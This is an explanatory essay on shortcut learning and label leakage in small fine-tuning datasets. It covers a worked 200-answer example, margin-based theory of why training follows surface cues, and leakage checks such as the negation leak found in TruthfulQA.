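# Shortcut Learning and Label Leakage in Small Fine-Tuning Datasets, and Marginal Balancing as a Countermeasure

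## Surface cues, shortcuts and label leakage

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on its training and test data by using cues that have little to do with the task. For example, a classifier meant to tell correct answers from incorrect ones may respond to an answer's length or to the word "not". Its scores stay high while length or wording correlates with the label, and fall when the correlation ends. Label leakage is the property of the data that makes this possible. Data has it when a model can predict the label from the input without using the feature the label is meant to record. Both problems are old in statistics and machine learning, and they matter a good deal for datasets of a few hundred examples, which researchers often use to adapt large language models or to study their internals.

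In an invented dataset of 200 answers to factual questions, human markers have judged 100 answers correct and 100 incorrect. The answers vary in length, and some contain a negation ("No, bats are not blind").

| Form of the answer | Correct | Incorrect | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated and long | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Negated and short | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Plain and long | 10 | 35 | 45 | 22% |
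| Plain and short | 30 | 35 | 65 | 46% |
| All answers | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

A classifier that ignores what the answers claim can still reach 65% accuracy, even though the bottom row looks fine. If it labels every negated answer correct and every plain answer incorrect, it is right about 60 negated answers (40 + 20) and 70 plain answers (35 + 35), or 130 out of 200. Random guessing would get 50%, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. The matching rule for length, "long means correct", gets 50 + 55 = 105 answers right, or 52.5%, which is hardly better than guessing.

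The label is meant to record whether the answer is true, so truth is the intended feature. Negation and length are surface cues here, properties of the input that the label is not meant to record. The negation rule fails on the other 70 answers, of which 30 are negated but incorrect and 40 are plain but correct. These are counterexamples, training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label.

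A researcher might use the 200 answers for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Or she might leave the model as it is and train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). In both cases, the training procedure receives inputs and labels, and nothing in them identifies truth, rather than negation, as the property to learn.

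### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the word "shortcut" much of its current meaning. The paper classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules do not fit the training data. An overfitting rule fits the training data but fails on new examples from the same source, as a model would if it had memorised the 200 answers. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source and fails only when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended solution still works after that change.

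Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were moved around, it did no better than chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules would have sorted the original pictures: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People would normally use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Likewise, negation is a shortcut in the 200 answers only because the goal was to detect truth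 rather than negation.

Their examples from practice include a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from each hospital's rate of the disease. Image models that recognise cows on grass can also fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data does not by itself remove such shortcuts, because a larger collection usually repeats the same regularities, such as grass in most photographs of cows.

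Language models have the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), Du, He and colleagues reviewed work on models that achieved state-of-the-art scores but might rely on dataset artefacts for their predictions. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models on six types of shortcut under four prompting strategies and found that the models relied on shortcuts to varying degrees. Both papers predate the models of 2026, so their findings on how much models rely on shortcuts are historical, but the definition of a shortcut still applies.

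### Why a held-out split does not reveal it

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold out a random part of the data, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-out part. This catches memorisation but does very little to catch a shortcut, as the arithmetic of the example shows.

Suppose the researcher trains on 160 answers and holds out 40 at random. On average, a random draw keeps the proportions of the full dataset, so the 40 will contain about 12 negated correct answers, 6 negated incorrect, 8 plain correct and 14 plain incorrect. The negation rule gets 12 + 14 = 26 of them right, which is 65% again, because the test set has the same association between negation and the label as the training set.

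A second classifier might judge whether answers are true, but do it poorly, getting about 65% right regardless of wording. It should also get about 26 of the 40 held-out answers right, matching the first classifier even though it works in a completely different way. This is why Geirhos and colleagues hold that a shortcut cannot be distinguished from the intended rule by testing on data from the same distribution.

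That claim is strictly true of the stars and moons, where position predicted the label in every picture, so no test picture could distinguish the two rules. It is less true of the 200 answers. About 14 of the 40 held-out answers are counterexamples, and the negation rule gets all of them wrong, while the weak judge of truth gets about nine right. The held-out answers therefore contain the evidence, but averaging them into an overall score hides it. To find it, the researcher has to sort the answers by negation, which she will only do if she already suspects negation.

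A more direct check uses a reversed test set, in which the cue-label association is the opposite of the one in training. Here, the set could contain 200 new answers, with 30 of the correct ones and 60 of the incorrect ones negated. The negation rule would get 30 + 40 = 70 right, or 35%, well below chance, while the weak judge of truth would stay at 65%. A test set with no association would also expose the negation rule, but by a smaller margin, because the rule would score 50%. Like the sorting, a reversed test set can only rule out reliance on the cue that the researcher thought to test.

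### Label leakage, overlap and preprocessing

"Leakage" covers several different faults, and the remedy for one often does nothing about another. The classic definition, from Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich's *Leakage in Data Mining*, is the introduction of information about the target that should not be "legitimately available to mine from". Leakage can occur in the features, when an input column contains something it should not, or in the training examples, when the model learns from cases it should not have seen. The 2012 journal version also covers ways to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over how the data were collected, as is the case for anyone who downloads a dataset.

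Label leakage is a problem with the features. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give the example of a study that predicted hypertension using the patient's anti-hypertensive drugs as an input. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and if she did, she would already know that the patient had hypertension.

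The negation cue is a little different from the drug example. A model judging an answer can always see its wording, so the cue is not leakage on a narrow reading of "legitimate", which asks only whether the information will be available at prediction time. However, the cue's association with the label will be missing then. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to cover this, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how the data was collected, sampled or preprocessed. They also count biased sampling of the test set as leakage, and give the example of pneumonia models that do not carry over from one hospital to another. The broad reading is more useful for text, where a cue such as length is nearly always visible and the question is whether it should predict anything.

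Train-test overlap occurs when the same example, or a near copy, appears in both the training and test data, so the model can recall the label instead of inferring it. Preprocessing leakage occurs when a researcher computes something from the whole dataset before splitting it, such as the average used to rescale a column, so that information from the test data reaches training.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measures how much these related kinds of leakage change AUC, by running a clean procedure and a faulty one on the same folds of each of up to 2,047 datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For example, negation alone has an AUC of 0.65 on the 200 answers. Preprocessing leakage made almost no difference. None of nine conditions raised the AUC by more than about 0.001, and a chain of three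 such errors lowered it slightly. Duplicating test rows in the training data at a rate of 10% added 0.013 to 0.026, and using test scores to choose among models or random seeds added 0.013 to 0.045.

The figures are larger for small datasets. When Roth cut larger datasets down to 200 rows and repeated several of the experiments, preprocessing still added only 0.002, but picking the best of several models on the test data added 0.068, and picking the best of ten random seeds added 0.084. Oversampling, which duplicates examples from the rarer class to even out the numbers, added the most, at 0.177. A small dataset should therefore be split before it is balanced by duplicating examples.

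These numbers don't measure the size of label leakage. Roth studied tabular data, not text, and excluded features that only domain knowledge can show to be illegitimate, a category that includes negation cues. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its raw result files were not yet public when it was revised in May 2026. It does support a ranking of the other faults, with rescaling before the split near the bottom.

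Overlap and test-set selection make a held-out score too optimistic about fresh data from the same source. A clean split that the researcher uses only once fixes both problems, but it doesn't remove label leakage. The negation rule's score of 65% is a fair estimate of how it would do on more answers from the same source, and is misleading only when taken as a measure of how well the classifier detects truth.

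Finding label leakage therefore requires a different test, a leakage check, which measures whether the label can be predicted from information that should not be enough to predict it. One common form is the partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only part of the input, such as the answer without the question. An even more limited version would receive only two flags per answer, "negated" and "long". On the 200 answers, its best accuracy is still 65%, but if it ranks the four groups defined by these flags by their share of correct answers, its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.715. So length carries information about the label, although it looked harmless by itself.

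### Class balance, marginal balancing and joint balancing

The 200 answers have class balance, that is, equal numbers of each label in the whole dataset. This stops a model from profiting by always guessing the commoner label. It puts no constraint on how the labels fall within the negated answers or within the long ones. Adding up the rows of the first table for one cue at a time shows what class balance has missed:

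| Cue value | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Plain | 40 | 70 | 36% |
| Long | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Short | 50 | 55 | 48% |

Marginal balancing makes the label distribution the same at every value of each surface cue, taking the cues one at a time. For these answers, half of which are correct, it would bring all four shares to 50%. It does not require class balance. If 30% of the negated answers and 30% of the plain answers were correct, negation would be marginally balanced even though most answers were incorrect. A model could score 70% by labeling every answer incorrect, but using negation would not raise its score.

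Joint balancing is stricter, because it makes the label distribution the same in every combination of cue values. In the first table, these combinations are the four groups, and only the negated short answers are currently split evenly. Length by itself is close to balanced, with 53% of long answers and 48% of short ones correct. But among negated answers, 80% of the long ones and 50% of the short ones are correct, while among plain answers the figures are 22% and 46%. These opposite patterns nearly cancel across the whole dataset, but a model that can combine the cues can use both.

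Joint balancing closes that gap, but the number of groups doubles with each two-valued cue. Two cues make four groups and ten make 1,024, which is more than 200 answers can fill.

"Marginal balancing" is not a settled term. Related work also uses "dataset balancing", "counterbalancing" and "decorrelation", and none of these corresponds exactly to one of the conditions above. Counterbalancing comes from experimental design, where it usually concerns the order or assignment of conditions. Decorrelation can refer to a change in the training procedure that leaves the data untouched. "Balanced" is the easiest to misread, because a "balanced dataset" may mean only that the two labels are equally common, which was already true of the 200 answers.

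## Why small datasets mislead and why training follows the cue

Among the 200 answers, 67% of the negated ones are correct but only 36% of the plain ones. A gap like this can be an accident of a small sample, or it can come from the habits of the people who wrote and selected the answers. Collecting more answers from the same source shrinks accidental gaps but leaves those that come from habit. Whatever causes the gap, whether a model learns to use negation or to judge truth depends on how training selects among the rules that fit the data.

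### Accidental cues

Suppose a cue is unrelated to the label, and each example is independently labelled "correct" with probability 50%. Among m examples that contain the cue, the share labelled "correct" averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√m. This standard deviation is about 11 percentage points for a cue that occurs 20 times, and 3.5 points for one that occurs 200 times.

A cue with 20 occurrences has a 4.1% chance of splitting 15 to 5 or worse, in either direction. Every word, word pair, punctuation mark and formatting habit is a potential cue, so text contains a great many of them. If 1,000 independent cues occur 20 times each, about 41 will split 15 to 5 or worse. If they occur 200 times each, as they might in a dataset of 2,000 examples, virtually none will show a 75% split, because 75% is then seven standard deviations from even.

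A model that relies on one of those 41 cues is overfitting rather than using a shortcut, so a held-out split can in principle catch the problem, but with 200 answers it often won't. A cue that occurs 20 times in the whole dataset occurs about four times in a held-out set of 40, and accuracy measured on 40 examples has a standard deviation of seven or eight percentage points.

### How people's habits enter the data

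*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple model of the gaps that do not go away. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels and binary features, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature i. The paper's example is the word "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews but can appear in a negative one, after a negation or in sarcasm. A system that understands the review should get its information from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very restrictive, and others have objected to treating every single-word correlation as spurious.

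A dataset may not meet the definition even if its task does. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a person draws candidate examples from an unbiased pool. If a candidate has the feature and label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Suppose r is 0.5 and there are 100 negated candidates, 50 correct and 50 incorrect (label 0). All 50 correct ones survive, but only 25 of the incorrect ones do, so the share that is correct rises to 50/75, or 67%. In general, this share is 1/(2 − r), which rises from 50% with no bias to 100% when the person rejects every candidate with the feature and label 0.

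A rejection rate of one half would therefore produce the split among negated answers in the running example, where 60 of 90 are correct. The plain answers, 70 of 110 incorrect, need a bias in the other direction, with the person rejecting about 43% of the plain correct candidates. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people work this way, only that the outcome resembles the effect of human bias on data. A writer who finds it natural to answer a common misconception with "No, ..." would produce the same imbalance without rejecting anything.

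To test whether a feature departs from 50%, they use the standard z-statistic for a proportion:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of occurrences. For negation, p̂ is 0.667 and n is 90, so z = 0.167/0.0527, or about 3.2. Chance would produce a share this high about once in a thousand tries, which is convincing if negation was the only cue the researcher tested.

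The result for negation is less convincing if the researcher tested every word. Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 cues and an overall error rate of 1%, the threshold rises to a z of about 4.3. Negation would then fail the test, since a cue with 90 occurrences needs at least 66 with the same label. A cue with 20 occurrences would need all 20 to have the same label. The correction excludes the 41 accidental cues from the previous calculation, but at this sample size it also discards most real biases. A researcher with 200 examples does better to list a few suspected cues in advance and test only those. The model can still learn a cue that falls below the threshold, whether the imbalance arose by chance or from a writer's habits.

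Larger datasets have the opposite problem. A rejection rate of only 10% moves the share to 52.6%, which gives a z of 0.5 at 90 occurrences and 5.3 at 10,000. Gardner and colleagues therefore conclude that departures from the competency condition become easier to detect as realistic datasets grow. They applied the test to SNLI, a large dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Even after correcting for 28,000 vocabulary items, they found many more suspicious words than earlier analyses, which had ranked words only by strength of association. The words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which are common words only slightly associated with that label.

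Models picked up these tilts. Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model single words as input and compared its predictions for the 50 words with the highest z for a label and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was only 2 points. This is weak evidence that small datasets do less harm, because the two tests used different models and z-values are lower in a small dataset even when the bias is equally strong. The models are also old and small by current standards, and single words are unnatural inputs, as Gardner and colleagues point out.

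Adding annotators helps to the extent that their biases differ. If one writer favours "not" in correct answers and another favours it in incorrect ones, the two biases cancel. Habits that come from shared instructions or ordinary word usage remain, however many people take part.

### Why training uses a cue it does not need

The usual explanation for shortcut learning is that the cue improves predictions. If a model judges truth imperfectly, a cue such as negation adds information, and using it lowers the error on data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression, in which some reliance on the cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

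Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a case where this explanation does not apply. In their simulation, the intended feature determines the label exactly, so a model that uses it gains nothing from the cue. The input has 300 dimensions. One is the intended feature, one is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger in scale, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and tested it on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

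With labels of +1 and −1, an example's margin is its label times the classifier's score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Even after a linear classifier gets every training example right, training can lower the loss by making the weights larger. Because the loss falls exponentially, nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the weights gradually turn in the direction that raises the smallest margin.

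Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier whenever some linear classifier separates the two classes. This classifier is the solution with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This criterion does not favour the intended feature. A feature with a large scale needs only a small weight to produce a given margin, so using it adds little to the norm.

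Puli and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the maximum-margin classifier will with high probability depend more on the cue than on the intended feature. This holds when fewer than a tenth of the training examples are counterexamples, the cue's scale is large enough, and there are enough noise dimensions relative to the number of counterexamples. The noise matters because the classifier uses it to memorise the counterexamples.

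### A worked example

In a version of the problem small enough to solve by hand, the cue has scale 3 and the intended feature has scale 1. A classifier with weight a on the cue and weight b on the intended feature gives a score of 3a + b to a positive example in which both indicate the right label.

If the training data contain no counterexamples, the only constraint is 3a + b ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest squared norm, 0.1, is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Using the intended feature alone would require b = 1 and a squared norm of 1, ten times as large. On a counterexample, the cue contributes −0.9 and the intended feature 0.1, for a margin of −0.8, so the classifier misclassifies it.

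With only these two features, a single counterexample in training would fix the problem. The classifier would need both 3a + b and −3a + b to be at least 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 0 and b = 1.

But real examples have many more features, and some, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase, appear in only one example. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with a private feature of scale 5 that is zero in all the others. A weight on a private feature changes the score of one training example and has no effect on new ones, which amounts to memorising that example.

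Suppose five of the 100 are counterexamples. The classifier can keep the weights (0.3, 0.1) and memorise those five. Each needs to rise from −0.8 to 1, which takes a private weight of 1.8/5 = 0.36. The squared norm is 0.1 + 5 × 0.36², or about 0.75. The best solution that ignores the cue sets b = 0.8 and makes up the missing 0.2 for each of the 100 examples with a private weight of 0.04. Its squared norm is 0.64 + 100 × 0.04² = 0.80. Relying on the cue and memorising the exceptions therefore gives a slightly smaller norm, even though the intended feature is right every time.

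The true optimum mixes these two solutions. It has a squared norm of about 0.46, with weights of 0.16 on the cue and 0.46 on the intended feature. On a new counterexample their contributions almost cancel, leaving a margin of −0.015, so the example is narrowly misclassified. The table gives the optimum for other numbers of counterexamples among the 100.

| Counterexamples in training | Weight on cue | Weight on intended feature | Margin on a new counterexample |
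|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The cue's weight reaches zero only when half the examples are counterexamples. With 50 examples that follow the cue and 50 counterexamples, reversing the sign of the cue's weight and swapping the two groups' private weights gives another solution with the same norm. If the cue's weight is not zero, the average of the two solutions also fits every example and has a smaller norm, so the minimum-norm solution must give the cue zero weight. Marginal balancing produces this even split when the two labels are equally common.

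Dataset size also matters for a reason other than chance. With counterexamples held at 5% of the data, the margin on a new counterexample rises from −0.02 to 0.28 when there are ten among 200, and to 0.78 when there are 50 among 1,000. Memorising 50 counterexamples carries ten times the penalty of memorising five, while the penalty for using the intended feature alone never exceeds 1. A small dataset has too few counterexamples to make the penalty for relying on the cue large.

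### Model size, noise and availability

Larger datasets have that advantage only when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analyse a noisy intended feature, which gets a constant fraction of all training examples wrong. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorise the counterexamples, while one that uses the intended feature has to memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. More data with the same mix increases both numbers in proportion, so the cue still requires less memorisation if counterexamples are rare enough. This case is more realistic for a label such as truth, which a model can probably judge only imperfectly.

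The title of their paper refers to overparameterisation, which means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. They trained image classifiers of different sizes on two datasets, giving extra weight to rare combinations of label and cue value. In one dataset, CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the cue was gender. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the combination where it did worst. The largest networks, which fitted the training data perfectly, had errors above 60% on their worst combination, although their average error was lower. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it has to find a rule that covers them. In simulations, larger models stopped doing harm when the cue agreed with the label in exactly half of the examples.

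A large language model fine-tuned on 200 examples is extremely overparameterised, and a linear probe on its activations usually is too. If the activations have several thousand dimensions, some linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 200 examples, even a random one, so the classes are linearly separable and the maximum-margin argument applies.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that weighting examples and deleting them have different effects in this regime. In the worked example, counting each of the five counterexamples 19 times would give the two groups equal weight in the loss, but it would not change the maximum-margin solution, which depends only on which examples the classifier must fit. Deleting 90 of the ordinary examples, so that five of each kind remain, reduces the cue's weight to zero and raises the margin on a new counterexample to 0.29. On CelebA, a large network trained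 on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weighting. Puli and colleagues warn that a model is more prone to overfitting on a dataset reduced in this way.

The cue's scale of 3 strongly affected the result in the example, and it represents a more general property of features, their availability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, from predictivity, meaning how reliably the feature indicates the label. They generated data with two features and made one more available by amplifying it. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, neural networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the less predictive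 of the two. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the amplified feature. In pictures containing a circle and a square, an image model relied more on whichever shape was larger.

Linear models, however, showed little of this bias, and Hermann and colleagues prove for a simplified case that linear networks have none. Differences in the data explain why this seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose classifier was linear. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples with 100 dimensions, and their two classes overlap. When no linear boundary separates the classes, cross-entropy has a single best solution at finite weights, and tripling the scale of a feature just divides its weight by three. Scale matters to a linear classifier only when the classes are separable, which they almost always are with a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions.

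Availability and predictivity may not be fully independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a cue rose with its correlation with the label. If so, reducing the correlation would make the cue both less predictive and less available.

Nonlinear networks can also follow a cue for reasons unrelated to memorisation. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) consider a label that depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the cue, usually agrees with the label. Each training step uses fresh data, so there is nothing to memorise. They prove that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. Once the network gets most examples right with a large margin, those examples contribute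 little gradient, and the network learns the intended rule more slowly. It ends up right on nearly all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all counterexamples, even with enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent. The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the input grows. For a constant share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule too but keeps the cue.

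### What changes in a fine-tuned language model

Several assumptions behind these results fail when a researcher fine-tunes a language model. The most important may be the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues' theorem is about gradient descent, but fine-tuning normally uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam converges to a different maximum-margin solution, one that keeps the largest weight small rather than the sum of squared weights. In the worked example without counterexamples or private features, this gives weights of (0.25, 0.25) and a margin of −0.5 on a counterexample. That is better than the −0.8 from gradient descent, but the counterexample is still misclassified.

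The change is drastic with private features, where a single counterexample is enough to reduce the cue's weight to zero. Only the largest weight counts, so memorising all 100 examples counts no more than memorising one. This result depends heavily on the artificial setup, which gives each private feature its own weight, and it would be rash to expect it in a language model. But it does show that the values of 0.75 and 0.80 in the worked example depend on the optimiser.

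The theory of Adam is also unsettled. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that the result above depends on computing each step from the full dataset. When each step uses one example, Adam converges to the same solution as gradient descent on some datasets. Fine-tuning generally uses small batches, which fall between these two cases.

Experiments suggest that Adam reduces the reliance on cues without removing it. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on four standard datasets, two of them text. But Puli and colleagues also used Adam, and ordinary training still reached a worst-group accuracy of only 60% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the cues are mentions of demographic groups. When they changed the loss to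 discourage very large margins, accuracy on the worst group rose to between 68% and 70%. This is good evidence that margins matter in practice, although a gap remained.

Fine-tuning also stops early. The maximum-margin direction is a limit, and Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to it typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. A run of a few passes over 200 examples ends far from the limit, so what the model has learned by then depends more on availability and the order of learning that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe than on the final margin. Stopping early, or using a high learning rate and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), may even help. Puli and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy on CelebA vary by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and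 weight decay.

Finally, the theory mostly assumes that training starts from small random weights, while a language model starts with features learned from large amounts of text. If it already represents truth clearly, the intended feature might have the larger scale, and training would then favor that feature over the cue, reversing the result of the worked example. But pretraining doesn't guarantee this, since Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds also influenced pretrained image models. Experiments with planted cues directly measure which cues are most available to a language model.

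In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) present what they describe as preliminary evidence on where fine-tuning stores what it learns from a cue. They took the change that fine-tuning made to the weights of three instruction-tuned language models and split it into components ordered by size. Removing the smaller components narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five on CivilComments and lowered accuracy by less than two points. In these models the response to the cue seems to be in the smaller components of the update, whereas a linear model in which the cue gets the largest weight would lead one to expect it in the larger ones.

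## Leakage checks on existing datasets

Most leakage checks use a simple classifier and take minutes, so researchers can run them before fine-tuning. They became well known through natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, in which a model judges how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A model should need both sentences to do this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported that models trained on the hypothesis alone got about 67% of SNLI right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among the three labels. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) extended the finding to ten datasets. The models in both papers are now obsolete, but the leakage is in the data, so a stronger model would find at least as much of it in the same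 sentences.

### What each check can find

Testing one cue at a time requires only a table of counts. On the 200 answers, this test detects negation (z = 3.2) but misses length, because the 5-point gap between long and short answers has a standard error of 7. Length helps predict the label only in combination with negation.

A partial-input baseline can use any cue in the wording of the answer, so nobody has to list the cues in advance. But a high score doesn't show which cue was responsible. The cause could be negation, topic words or, if the classifier is a language model, information from pretraining about which answers are true.

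A classifier on a few named surface features is easier to interpret. The researcher computes these features for each answer, such as its word count and number of negations, and fits a logistic regression, which predicts the label from their weighted sum. Refitting without one feature shows how much the result depended on it.

The type of classifier matters, though. On the 200 answers, a logistic regression given only the flags "negated" and "long" does no better than negation alone, because length has opposite effects in negated and non-negated answers and so gets a weight near zero. The regression needs a third flag for answers that are both negated and long to reach the AUC of 0.715 obtained by ranking the four groups. A small decision tree would reach the same AUC without the third flag.

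A metadata check tries to predict the label from metadata alone, using fields such as the publisher, the date, the file size or the record's position in the list. These fields rarely have a legitimate connection with the label, so a successful prediction usually indicates a leak. However, a model that never sees these fields can exploit the leak only if the content reveals them, as house style can reveal the publisher.

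### Folds, shuffled labels and sample size

A held-out set of 40 answers is too small for any of these checks. A classifier must get 27 of 40 right to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, and the negation rule gets about 26. Five-fold cross-validation tests all 200 answers instead. The researcher divides them into five parts, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has been scored by a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The threshold is then 115 correct out of 200, and the negation rule gets about 130.

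Related examples have to stay in the same fold. If several claims come from one court judgment and tend to have the same outcome, a classifier trained on one of them can recognise the case and score too high on the others. Splitting paired answers can cause the opposite error. If the correct answer about bats is in the training folds and the incorrect answer paired with it is in the test fold, the classifier may learn that "bats" indicates a correct answer. That is wrong for the test answer, and it can push the score below chance and hide a real leak.

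To find out what scores chance produces, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, often thousands of times. For paired answers, she swaps the two labels within each question with probability one half, so each question keeps one correct answer. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real data. Unlike a textbook formula, this comparison accounts for the noise from fitting the classifier.

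Sample size limits what these checks can detect. If a leak lets a classifier reach 55% accuracy where chance is 50%, detecting it with 80% power (a significant result in four out of five such datasets) takes about 780 scored examples. With 200 examples, the check would detect it only a little over a quarter of the time. The smallest leak that 200 examples can detect with 80% power is one that allows about 60% accuracy. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the classifier already uses the rule, whereas in practice it has to learn the rule from 160 examples. A clean result on 200 examples therefore rules out a gross leak but is only weak evidence against a moderate one.

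### Negation in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The options in its original multiple-choice format leaked many of the correct answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a small classifier could come close to state-of-the-art accuracy without seeing the question, using test-taking tricks such as picking the odd one out and eliminating options that paraphrase each other. In January 2025, Lin and colleagues released a second version with only two answers per question, one correct and one incorrect, which rules out those tricks. But in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone, and it reached 83% accuracy on the second version.

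Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked the two-answer version with features that cannot encode knowledge of the facts. For each of the 1,580 answers in its 790 pairs, they computed six numbers: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, its rate of hedging words such as "probably", its length in words, the average length of its words, and the share of its words that are distinct. They fitted a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, keeping both answers in a pair in the same fold. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. When they swapped labels within pairs 10,000 times, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the observed AUC is about 13 standard deviations above chance.

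| Features the classifier receives | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| Without hedging | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Without the three length and vocabulary features | 0.685 | 0.674 |
| Without the two negation features | 0.582 | 0.592 |

Negation accounts for most of the leak, and most of the negation comes from a few common words. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and none. Removing only the negation cue would leave a smaller leak, with an AUC of 0.592, still well above chance. Removing one feature at a time can also be misleading. Dropping the flag for an opening negation changed almost nothing because the count of negation words contains nearly the same information.

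The same six features gave very different results on 13 other benchmarks. A selection:

| Benchmark | Texts | Accuracy | AUC | 95% interval for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
| SNLI | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
| OpenBookQA | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
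| PIQA | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
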